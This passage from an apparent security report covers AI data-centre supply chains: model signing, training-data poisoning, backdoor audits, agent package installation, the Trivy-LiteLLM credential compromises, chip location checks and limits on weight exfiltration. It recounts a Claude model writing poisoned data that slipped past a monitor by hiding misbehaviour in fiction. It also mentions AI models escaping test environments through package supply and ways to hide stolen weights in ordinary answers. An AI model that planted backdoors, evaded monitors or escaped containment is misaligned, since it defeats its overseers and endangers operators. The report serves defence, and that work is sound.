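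Model signing extends code signing to a whole model. The publisher hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so a customer can detect a change to any file. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a free tool for this in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue at about the same time. Nobody seems to have counted signed models the way Kellas and colleagues counted pickle files, and a site should expect many downloads to be unsigned.

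As with ordinary software, a signature would reveal a change made after signing but not one made before. A developer could unknowingly sign a backdoored model if the backdoor came from the training data.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

Developers train language models largely on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be impractical for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) by training 72 models from scratch.

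The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers measured success by perplexity, a score of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the writing was visibly broken.

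The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. The trigger then raised perplexity by more than 200, while the models still wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text.

The researchers saw the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a purpose. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack needed about the same number of poisoned examples whether the clean data contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

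These results suggest that poisoning is easier than people had thought, but they don't prove that 250 web pages could corrupt a commercial model. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a subtler one may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers add later. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But Anthropic reported in 2024 that deceptive behaviour its researchers had trained into models survived safety training, although they had not planted it through web text.

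Reading a random sample of the training data is unlikely to reveal a small number of poisoned documents. If 250 out of 200 million documents are poisoned, an inspector who reads 100,000 at random has about a 12 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

### Poisoned data that passes screening

Software can screen every document, but an attacker can write data that passes the screening. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic by telling a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those the company uses and make a small research model misbehave. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

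Screening is only one of Anthropic's defences, and the researchers deliberately gave the attacker an advantage. An outside attacker would usually have fewer attempts and could not see the monitor. A site that screens data can keep these limits in place by keeping its tool private and not telling suppliers exactly why it rejected something.

Screening also tends to judge each example separately. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes datasets made up entirely of individually harmless examples as the hardest to detect. Training a trial model on the suspect data and testing how it behaves would be more thorough, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) that this can mislead too.

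Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so the data contained no German words. A fresh copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A model trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training for the same number of steps on only the Michael lists produced no German, so longer training was not the cause.

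A harmful version of the experiment used examples of a model cheating on tests, each with an instruction to care only about passing. Training on these examples alone raised the model's rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 4.3 to 6.7 per cent. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction replaced four-fifths of the data, the rate rose to 15.7 per cent. It stayed at 4.5 per cent under the ordinary instruction, so a routine test would have missed the change.

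Clarke and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name Michael always appear together, and training links the hidden trait to the task, not the name. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the trait that appears when a prompt contains the trigger is

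*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. The value *q* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the poisoned ones. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (*a* = 50, *c* = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples and clean data of exactly the same kind (*q* = 1), the formula gives these results:

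| Clean examples added | Share of the trait that appears |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 76% |

With unrelated clean data (*q* = 0), the share stays at 3 per cent. The researchers chose the constants to show the shape of the effect, so the small gap between 76 per cent and the measured 72 per cent is not evidence for the formula. The formula also doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

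Souly and colleagues found that clean data made little difference, which seems to conflict with this. But their fine-tuning sets always included harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, which may have supplied the contrast from the start.

Clarke and colleagues mostly used two small models and poisoned data they had made themselves, so nobody knows how strong the effect is in large models. A site that combines a supplier's dataset with its own should still test a model trained on the final mixture, not only one trained on the supplier's part. The researchers also suggest removing anything that identifies the data's source, such as a template or tag, but haven't tested this. Removing the names from every example did reduce the German answers to zero, but an operator would not know which feature was the trigger.

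### What tests of a finished model can show

Most sites download a finished model and never see its training data, so they have to test the model itself. Such tests can catch a model that misbehaves openly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a human auditor working with an automated one examined five models. They identified all three that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and cleared the two harmless ones. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their behaviour, but a real attacker probably would.

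If a model handles 3,000 varied requests without a problem, staff can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one in 1,000 requests of that kind, by the same arithmetic as for sampling boards. They can't conclude that it has no trigger because, as with a hardware Trojan, there are too many triggers to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 125 trillion possible three-word triggers.

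Sometimes an approximate trigger is enough. In Clarke and colleagues' cheating experiment, an instruction that resembled the original raised the rate of misaligned answers to about 10 per cent, twice that of the untrained model. But the language-switching models that Souly and colleagues tested mostly did not switch languages when given phrases similar to the trigger.

Staff are more likely to find a backdoor if they consider where an attacker would want it to act. A trigger meant for one site has to occur in that site's work, so the tests should include the site's real project names, file types and software, as well as future dates. The tests should also run on the accelerators the site will use, in case the backdoor is split between the model and the chip.

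Examining a model's internal activity may help, but the results are mixed. Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes of this activity could detect when models with known backdoors were about to misbehave. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built on that work in November 2026 by trying to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by altering their internal activity. Changes based on the earlier probe's questions worked no better than random ones. Changes based on the actual trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know it. A probe might still detect a backdoor that can't be switched off this way, but the experiment gives no reason to expect an easy way to switch backdoors off.

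Harabor and colleagues were worried about modified copies of well-known models. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has altered the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. That alteration alone changes a model's hash, so comparing it with the original's can't show whether someone also added a backdoor. Sites should use the original model if they can.

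A site can also test the staff who check its models. Anthropic's AuditBench is a public set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. A manager could mix a few of these with ordinary models and see how many the staff identify before relying on them to judge an unknown model.

### Packages that AI agents choose

AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, have become another way for packages to enter a site. An agent can search a public registry, choose a package and install it without anyone's approval, according to CSO Online's *Supply-chain attacks take aim at your AI coding agents* (2026). If the agent installs the newest version within seconds, the site loses the protection of waiting for others to discover a malicious release.

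Attackers have begun to tailor malicious packages to these agents. In the PromptMink campaign, the North Korean group Famous Chollima published malicious packages with descriptions designed to make language models choose them. CSO Online reports that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, co-authored a change that added one of these packages to a real project. According to The Hacker News (2026), the change dates from February 2026 and exposed users' cryptocurrency wallets to the attackers. The change is evidence that a model helped to install the package, but not that the description influenced the model's choice.

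The packages that an agent or programmer would pick contained no malicious code but imported other packages that did, so a reviewer who read only the chosen package would have found nothing wrong. The attackers quickly replaced the malicious packages whenever somebody detected or removed them.

Language models also sometimes invent package names. An attacker who guesses such a name can register it and wait for agents to install the package, a method known as slopsquatting. One researcher registered an invented name and found that 237 repositories downloaded the package.

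Security agencies advise organisations to keep their own registry of trusted components, limit agents to an approved list and require a person to approve each new installation. An isolated site needs an internal registry because its agents can't reach a public one. If an agent invents a package name, the installation will fail because the registry has no such package. The approval should cover the exact version and hash of every package that the chosen one imports. A list of names alone would have let in the malicious versions of LiteLLM, a genuine library. A site could also remove publishers' descriptions from its registry, so that agents see only text that staff have checked.

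The approval step will become less effective if agents send dozens of requests a day and people start approving them without reading them. Instructing agents to use approved packages wherever possible keeps the number of requests manageable. In 2026, AI models under test got out of their test environments through software that supplied packages to them, so the internal registry needs as much protection as any other opening in the perimeter.

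### Admitting a model or dataset

A site can combine these checks in one procedure:

1. **Source.** Staff download the model from its original developer, not from somebody who has modified it. They record the exact version, the model it is based on, and what the developer discloses about the training data. For a dataset, they record who collected it and who could add to it.
2. **Signature.** They check the signature if there is one, and compare the hash of every file with a value from a separate channel. If the publisher offers neither, they compare two separate downloads, as for a software update.
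3. **Format.** They accept weights-only files, discard pickle copies and read any Python code that the model needs. Datasets can contain pickle files and scripts too. A file that the scanner can't read goes no further.
4. **Isolated loading.** They open the files on a computer that has no network connection and holds no secrets. They watch for new programs, changed files and attempted connections, then wipe the computer.
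5. **Behavioural tests.** They give the model the site's own kinds of work, with and without likely triggers, and compare its answers with those of an unrelated model. For a dataset, they test a model trained on the final mixture.
6. **Record of what remains unknown.** They write down what they could not check, and a named person decides where the site may use the model.

For a typical download, the record might state that the developer has not published the training data, that the files came without a signature, and that 3,000 test requests revealed no problem but could not rule out a trigger. This is more useful than a pass mark to whoever decides how to use the model. A model with this record may be acceptable for summarising manuals, but it should not change cooling equipment settings unless a person checks each change. The record should also list every model that staff later fine-tune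 from this one, because those models may inherit a backdoor and staff will have to find them if somebody discovers one.

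## Controlling suppliers and contractors that have access

Suppliers keep passwords to their customers' systems, signing keys, drawings and copies of data, and a thief can take these from the supplier without going near the customer's site. Checking a server or a model file on arrival doesn't prevent this. In March 2026, attackers used stolen credentials to move from a security scanner to a widely used AI library, and from there to a company that prepares training data for several leading AI laboratories.

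### From a security scanner to an AI library

Trivy is a free program that looks for known flaws in other software. Aqua Security develops it on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and run automatic builds. Many projects run Trivy during every build, often on a machine that also holds the passwords for publishing the finished program.

In late February an attacker exploited a mistake in the settings of Trivy's build system and stole an access token, a long password that one program uses to log in to another. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that the company disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but missed some. In an advisory quoted by SecurityWeek, the maintainers admitted that the replacement "was not atomic", meaning they had not cancelled all the credentials at the same time. While an old credential still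 works, an attacker may be able to use it to read the new ones.

On 19 March the attacker used the remaining access to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside other people's builds. Projects using those labels now received malware, even if they had used the same version for years. The altered component collected passwords and keys, then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

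Aqua Security says this attack was contained at about 20:38 UTC that evening, but its list of exposure periods runs until 05:40 the next morning. On 22 March the attacker published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a public library of ready-to-run software. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) classes some downloads up to 01:36 UTC on 23 March as unsafe. Aqua had therefore failed twice in one month to shut the attacker out completely.

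LiteLLM lets a program use models from many AI companies through one interface, so a machine that runs it may hold keys to all of them. Its build system ran Trivy without specifying a version. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) identifies the attackers as the criminal group TeamPCP and concludes that the altered scanner stole the token for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. The attackers published a malicious version at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and another 13 minutes later.

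The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), but for 2 hours and 32 minutes according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). PyPI's figure is more credible, because the registry quarantined the package and did not receive its first malware report until 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. People and automatic builds downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, though one company's build machines can account for many downloads.

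Customers' hash checks passed because the attackers had published through the real account. But neither malicious version appeared in LiteLLM's public source code, so comparing the package with the source would have exposed both. The person who discovered the malware had never knowingly installed LiteLLM. A plug-in for his coding tool had installed it, and he investigated when his computer ran out of memory.

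### What Mercor confirmed and what the extortionists claimed

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data for AI companies. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026). By 31 March, Mercor had become the first organisation to publicly confirm a breach through LiteLLM (SANS Internet Storm Center, 2026). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data. Mercor published the results of its own investigation on 25 June (Mercor, 2026).

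| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by Lapsus$ or alleged in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Total taken | No figure | About 4 terabytes |
| Experts | Sensitive information of "a very limited subset" of nearly five million people | 211 gigabytes of candidate records and about 3 terabytes of video and identity documents |
| Customers | "Very limited" impact | Unconfirmed reports mention datasets and details of secret projects |
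| Source code | Not mentioned | 939 gigabytes |
| Mercor's employees | No data affected | No separate claim |

According to *Mercor Data Breach*, a summary by the law firm Hausfeld, the complaint takes the larger figures from public reporting, so the lawsuit is not independent support for them. Lapsus$ published samples, which makes some theft likely but does not establish how much was taken. Extortionists gain by exaggerating a theft, and a company has reasons to describe it in modest terms. Even one per cent of five million experts would be 50,000 people. Nobody has publicly explained how the attackers got from the stolen credentials to Mercor's data.

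The damage to Mercor's business is also disputed. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary, reports that Meta halted its work with the company. Mercor said in June that all the leading laboratories had increased their work with it over the previous few months.

A laboratory could have trained its models on a perfectly isolated site and still lost information this way. According to Mercor, the effect on customers was limited because many of them had its experts work on the customers' own platforms. This precaution is useful for any site that shares sensitive data, because thieves can't steal data from a supplier that never stored it.

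### The key that LiteLLM forgot to cancel

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, but attackers took it over again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to 27 May, when somebody at the company published a settings file that contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the exposed keys needed cancelling, but they never cancelled the master key.

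On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the tool. The agents needed a GitHub token to propose changes to code, but the one they had belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organisation and could change almost anything there. The same day, the attacker used that token to steal the tokens of two engineers.

A release normally needed approval from a special account that worked only on one device in LiteLLM's office. That week the company had relaxed the rule to publish corrections faster, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October the attacker started a malicious release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. The attacker had first needed to alter the release process, which meant switching off its protections with the owner's token. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the approval rule in the same way.

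According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the package appeared on PyPI at about 11:39 UTC, an outside researcher reported it at 12:06, LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI quarantined it at 13:23. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads and that the attackers were trying out stolen Amazon cloud credentials within about four and a half hours of the upload.

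### How one theft opens the next supplier

In both attacks on LiteLLM, the attackers used one organisation's credentials to publish software that stole credentials from others. Some of the new victims were also suppliers, so the attackers could use their credentials in the same way. Three days after the March release of LiteLLM, a malicious version of the Telnyx communications library appeared on PyPI. OpenSourceMalware thinks the Telnyx token was probably among those stolen through LiteLLM.

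A worm can do this without anyone directing it. In September 2025, Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. When a programmer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and tokens. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it added itself to that programmer's other packages and published them. CISA counted more than 500 affected packages. The widely quoted figure of 25,000 projects comes from a second wave in November, and most of those were repositories that the worm created to publish what it had stolen.

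TeamPCP used the same method in March 2026, with npm tokens stolen from builds that ran Trivy. Its worm infected 28 packages in under a minute. In May, another attack, which researchers called Mini Shai-Hulud, produced malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages, according to LiteLLM (2026).

A simple model shows when such a worm keeps growing. Suppose that each compromised publisher's packages reach *b* other publishers on average, and that the worm can use the credentials of a share *s* of them. The average number of new publishers that each one infects is then

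*R* = *b* × *s*

If *b* is 3 and every stolen credential works, *R* is 3, and the fifth round alone infects 243 publishers. If better controls reduce *s* to 0.3, *R* falls to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out after about ten publishers in all, counting the first. These numbers are invented, and the model ignores overlap between victims. In this model, controls can stop an epidemic without stopping every theft. The earlier formula for many suppliers misses this spread because it treats each compromise as independent.

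### Which control would have cut which link

| Link in the chain | Time from theft or exposure to use | What would have cut it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker returns to Trivy | About 20 days | Cancelling every credential at once, or credentials that expire within hours |
| LiteLLM's build runs the altered scanner | | A fixed version, identified by its hash |
| The scanner finds the publishing token | | Scanning on a machine that holds no publishing password |
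| The attackers publish LiteLLM with it | About 5 days | Publishing without a stored password |
| Customers install the malicious version | Minutes to hours | Fixed versions and a delay of a few days |
| An attacker uses LiteLLM's exposed key | 136 days | Cancelling it in May |
| The agents' token opens everything else | Same day | A token that can only propose changes |
| Stolen tokens approve a release | 11 days | Approval on a separate device, under a rule the owner's token can't change |

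Mercor is missing from the table because the public record doesn't show which of its credentials the attackers used.

A project can publish to PyPI without a stored password by proving its identity for each release. The project first tells PyPI which build process may publish its package. When that process runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement identifying the project and process. PyPI checks the statement and returns a token that expires within minutes, so a thief who searches the build machine the next day will find no working publishing credential.

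LiteLLM adopted this method, which PyPI calls Trusted Publishers, after the March attack. It didn't help in October, because the attacker controlled the approved build process, and the company's own systems built, signed and published the malware. Short-lived credentials also do little to stop a worm that uses a token seconds after stealing it. Limiting what each token can do is a better defence against such a worm, because it can't use a token for one package to infect the publisher's others.

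Complete revocation is simple in principle but disruptive. Staff have to list every secret that the attacker could have read, including any reachable with the first stolen one, and cancel them all before issuing replacements. Builds and services stop in the meantime, so companies are tempted to replace credentials gradually. In October LiteLLM accepted the disruption and removed all but one member from its GitHub organisation. Finally, somebody should try each old credential to confirm that it fails, which takes little effort and would have exposed the mistake in May.

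Suppliers sometimes install equipment with a maintenance password that they use for every customer, so an attacker who learns it from one customer can use it at another. Staff at an isolated site should replace such passwords before connecting the equipment, and ask the supplier to show that no other built-in account exists.

### Engineers who come to the site

A visiting engineer can have as much access as any software token, and contractors were the most likely way into Natanz. Before the visit, staff should know who is coming, which machine needs work, and which files and parts the engineer will bring. The files should go through the usual checks. The engineer should use a site laptop with the supplier's tools already installed and leave all other devices outside.

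The engineer then gets an account that works only on the machine under repair and expires at the end of the visit. An escort watches the work, and the laptop records what the engineer does. The best escort is a technician who could do much of the job, because someone who doesn't understand the work can stop the engineer from wandering off but won't notice an unnecessary firmware change. Afterwards, staff compare the machine's firmware and settings with the records from before the visit. Failed disks stay at the site, where staff destroy them.

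Suppliers may object that their diagnostic tools run only on their own laptops, or that the warranty requires their staff to do repairs. The site can negotiate these terms more easily before it buys the equipment than after something breaks. Large AI data centres may find it cheaper to train their own staff for routine replacements and save escorted visits for unusual faults. Remote maintenance needs a network connection, so an isolated site has to refuse it and accept slower repairs.

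### What suppliers should have to report

Contracts should require suppliers to report the exposure of any credential that could alter the product or open a customer's data, as well as confirmed breaches. Customers can't cancel a stolen credential they don't know about. Aqua Security announced the February theft on 1 March, which gave users 18 days to pin the version of Trivy they used. The public learned of LiteLLM's exposed key only after the October attack. A clause that covers only confirmed breaches would not have required the company to disclose the exposure in May, because nobody had used the key yet.

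Some laws set deadlines for reporting security incidents. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators in critical sectors, including data centres, must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of digital products sold in the EU to report exploited flaws and severe incidents within 24 hours. American defence contractors generally have 72 hours to report. These reports go to the authorities first, so a site still needs a contract clause that requires the supplier to warn it directly.

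A contract can't make a supplier report a breach it hasn't noticed, and SolarWinds didn't notice its own for months. Many essential software packages are also free, and their maintainers have no contractual obligations to users. A site that depends on such a package can pay for a supported version or assign someone to follow the project's security notices.

### Whether to exclude suppliers by country

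IAPS and others who want critical components made outside China argue that a Chinese company can't easily refuse its government. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and 2021 rules require companies to report newly found flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, possibly before a fix exists.

Evidence of actual tampering is weaker. The implants in ZBT's routers are real, but their purpose is unclear. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found undocumented radio devices in some Chinese power inverters and batteries, which could let someone bypass a firewall. Its sources were anonymous and did not name the manufacturers or say how many devices were found.

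Critics of excluding suppliers point first to cost and delay. In 2020 Congress set aside $1.9 billion to help small American telephone companies replace equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. The regulator later put the cost at almost $5 billion, and Congress supplied the rest only in December 2024. Some parts have few makers, so a buyer who rejects one may become more dependent on another, which makes a single compromise of that maker more damaging. One company, TSMC, already makes most of the world's advanced chips, largely in Taiwan.

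Other states tamper with products too. The NSA intercepted American equipment in transit, and the exploding pagers carried a Taiwanese brand. For decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to more than 100 governments. An operator in India or Brazil could reasonably worry about American suppliers for the same reasons that an American operator worries about Chinese ones. A ban on Chinese components would also not have prevented any step of the compromise that spread from Trivy to LiteLLM to Mercor.

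A site that expects an attack from a particular state has good reason to avoid that state's suppliers for the components that control the most and are hardest to inspect, such as management controllers. The case for avoiding them is much weaker for a cable or power supply that staff can test and replace. A friendly country of origin does not justify skipping any checks, because criminals and foreign agents can break into suppliers anywhere.

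American law mostly restricts what the government and its contractors may buy. Since 2019, it has barred federal agencies from buying telecommunications and surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei, and since 2020 from signing contracts with firms that use that equipment. Starting in December 2027, another law will restrict federal purchases of electronics containing chips from three Chinese manufacturers. The Commerce Department can also ban a foreign supplier's products from the whole American market, as it did with Kaspersky's software in 2024.

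The EU has relied more on risk assessment. NIS2 requires operators to consider the security of their suppliers but doesn't name any country. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act that would allow binding restrictions on high-risk suppliers in 18 critical sectors. The European Parliament and the member states must approve the proposal. In November 2025 Reuters reported that the Chinese government had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips.

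### China's questions to Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20, an accelerator the company had designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator noted that American politicians wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

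Nvidia denied that its chips have any backdoor that would let someone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips contain no off-switch or spyware and never should. He compared proposals to add such features with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American design for encrypted telephones with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip, and the government abandoned it.

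Neither statement settles the matter for a buyer. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so the regulator had a reason beyond security to raise doubts, and Nvidia had sales to protect. Outsiders can't confirm Nvidia's denial, because the design is secret and inspection can't rule out a hidden circuit. Even if a chip is clean today, only Nvidia can sign its firmware, so the company could add a control later, willingly or under a government order. An isolated site has some protection because no update reaches its accelerators until staff carry it in.

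### Location checks and off-switches in AI chips

The American proposals are meant to stop smuggling, because export officials can't easily tell where a chip goes after its first sale. One method measures how quickly a chip responds. A server at a known place sends a challenge, which the chip signs and returns as in attestation. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of *t* milliseconds means the chip is at most 100 × *t* kilometres from the server, or 500 kilometres for a 5-millisecond round trip.

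A fast answer is good evidence that the chip is near the server, because no signal can travel faster than light, unless somebody has copied the chip's key to a computer nearby. A slow answer proves nothing, since a smuggler can delay it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report for IAPS by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, favours this method over satellite positioning, whose signals are easier to fake and hard to receive indoors.

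An off-switch would go further. In a 2024 design by James Petrie, an accelerator's firmware requires a signed licence that covers a limited amount of computing. When the licence runs out, the chip stops until its owner installs a new one. A government could therefore disable smuggled chips by refusing to renew their licences, without having to find them or send them a command.

Critics such as Reber see the control as a new weakness. Someone who stole the licensing key could let smuggled chips run forever. Someone who blocked renewals, or found a way to cancel licences, could stop thousands of data centres at once, including those used by hospitals and armies. The licensing system would be an unusually good target for a supply-chain attacker, because it would connect to every customer.

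Designers say the simplest proposals give nobody control over the chip, because a location check only returns a signed number. For licences, they suggest splitting the signing power among several organisations. If three of five key-holders must sign and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year, the chance that an attacker gets at least three keys that year is about 0.001 per cent. This protects against theft, but a government with authority over all five could still order them to refuse a renewal. The firmware that enforces the licence could also contain mistakes, so designers recommend publishing it for outside review.

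Network-based location checks don't suit isolated sites, because their accelerators can't respond to an outside server without breaching the air gap. Such a site would need an exemption or physical inspections instead. Licences could arrive as signed files on a disc, but the site would then depend on a foreign government's continued approval, so it should hold enough licences in reserve to keep operating during a dispute.

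In December 2025, Nvidia announced optional monitoring software that can report where a customer's accelerators are. The company stressed that the software only reads information and can't switch a chip off. It helps honest owners keep track of their equipment but won't catch smugglers, who can choose not to install it.

The main bill in Congress is the Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses in May 2025. It would require exported advanced chips to have location verification within six months of the bill becoming law, and would require sellers to report chips that turn up in the wrong place. It does not mandate an off-switch, but it calls for a study of further mechanisms. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

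## Limiting and detecting a component that is already compromised

Every check described so far can miss something, so a site should also plan for a compromised component already running inside it. Theft and sabotage call for different defences, because a thief has to get data out, which the site can restrict, while a saboteur may not need any contact with the outside.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

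Model weights are much larger than most secrets, so a site can make them slow to steal by capping the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold them. Stealing two terabytes of weights would take about 44 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about 185 days at 1 megabit per second.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, pointed out that a cap on uploads might protect a model's weights even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers. This works only if the servers can't change the cap, so Thiergart and colleagues call for hardware to enforce it around each "weight enclave", an isolated group of machines with access to the weights. Under their proposal, any transfer above the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media.

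Anthropic announced a preliminary version of such limits in *Activating ASL3 Protections*. Its February 2026 risk report lists them among ten protections for model weights, but Anthropic does not intend the programme to stop state attackers with novel methods. The August report kept the ten protections and the exclusion, according to an outside commentary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

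A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than the site's legitimate traffic. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (2026) estimates that OpenAI sends out about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model's weights are also about a terabyte, so a cap alone would delay a thief by only a day. An isolated site that serves only its own staff can set a much lower cap. The same post estimates that a group of about 20 AI researchers received 0.7 gigabytes a day from models and coding agents. A link of 1 megabit per second carries 10.8 gigabytes a day, enough for about 300 such people.

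Compressing the answers would allow an even lower cap. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, had a model shorten its answers, then compressed them to about 3 per cent of their original size. In a more extreme method, a small model outside the protected area sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions, so only ten bits have to leave the area. This recovered 23 to 72 per cent of the performance gap between the two models on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. Much of the gain came from the small model reconsidering its own work. The method is too unreliable for daily use.

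### Compression, partial theft and other ways out

Attackers can also compress a model's weights before stealing them. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that a thief, unlike an ordinary user, can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to just over one. After retraining on about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original was trained on, the model lost only 1.6 per cent on a standard knowledge test.

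The researchers think larger models may shrink by a factor of 100 or more, but they base that estimate on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals. When they compressed and retrained a seven-billion-parameter model, it scored 48.5 on the same test, compared with about 70 for the original, though they gave it much less retraining. The factor also depends on how the owner stores the weights. If the thief kept one bit per parameter, a model stored at eight bits would shrink about eightfold, while one stored at sixteen bits would shrink about sixteenfold.

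Brown and colleagues calculate the chance that a theft goes undetected as (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the daily chance of detection and *T* is the number of days the theft takes. The table applies this formula to the 2-terabyte example, assuming a 5 per cent daily chance of detection.

| Amount sent | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 megabit per second | Chance of escaping detection at 1 megabit |
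|---|---|---|---|
| All 2 terabytes | 44 hours | 185 days | Under 0.01% |
| One-eighth | 5.6 hours | 23 days | 31% |
| One-sixteenth | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 55% |
| One-hundredth | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 91% |

A site should therefore base its cap on the compressed size. To keep the 185 days against sixteenfold compression, the limit would have to be about 62 kilobits per second, roughly what the group of 20 researchers used.

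A thief could also hide the weights inside ordinary answers, which a filter would treat as normal text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking those answers on separate, isolated hardware. A model chooses each word or part of a word using random numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. A second machine with the same model, request and seed can work out what the first should have written, allowing for small rounding differences. Hiding data in an answer makes it differ from the expected text. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the check left less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic usable for hidden data. Stealing a terabyte would then take more than 200 days instead of about one, though compressing the data would shorten that time.

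A cap on the rate of outgoing data does not protect small files. Many organisations customise a public model by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights that may take up 10 to 200 megabytes. At 1 megabit per second, an attacker could copy it out in 80 seconds to 27 minutes. Even normal use can leak part of a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that somebody who sends enough requests can work out approximate weights or details of the design, and suggests limiting the rate of requests if this proves a real threat.

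The cap also has to cover every route out. IAPS lists management networks and covert channels, as well as the main network, as ways for data to leave, and SecurityWeek reports that the security company Lava counts insecure management networks among the ten main risks to AI data centres. If the management controllers in 500 servers each had their own 1-megabit-per-second route out, together they could send 2 terabytes in under nine hours.

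*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that a thief could also carry the weights out on a hard drive. A cap on network speed does not prevent this. Encryption with keys stored elsewhere makes a stolen drive useless. The site should also search people and equipment on the way out, and require two people to approve any copy. These precautions matter more if the cap leads the site to move its own large files on disks.

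### Sabotage without outside contact

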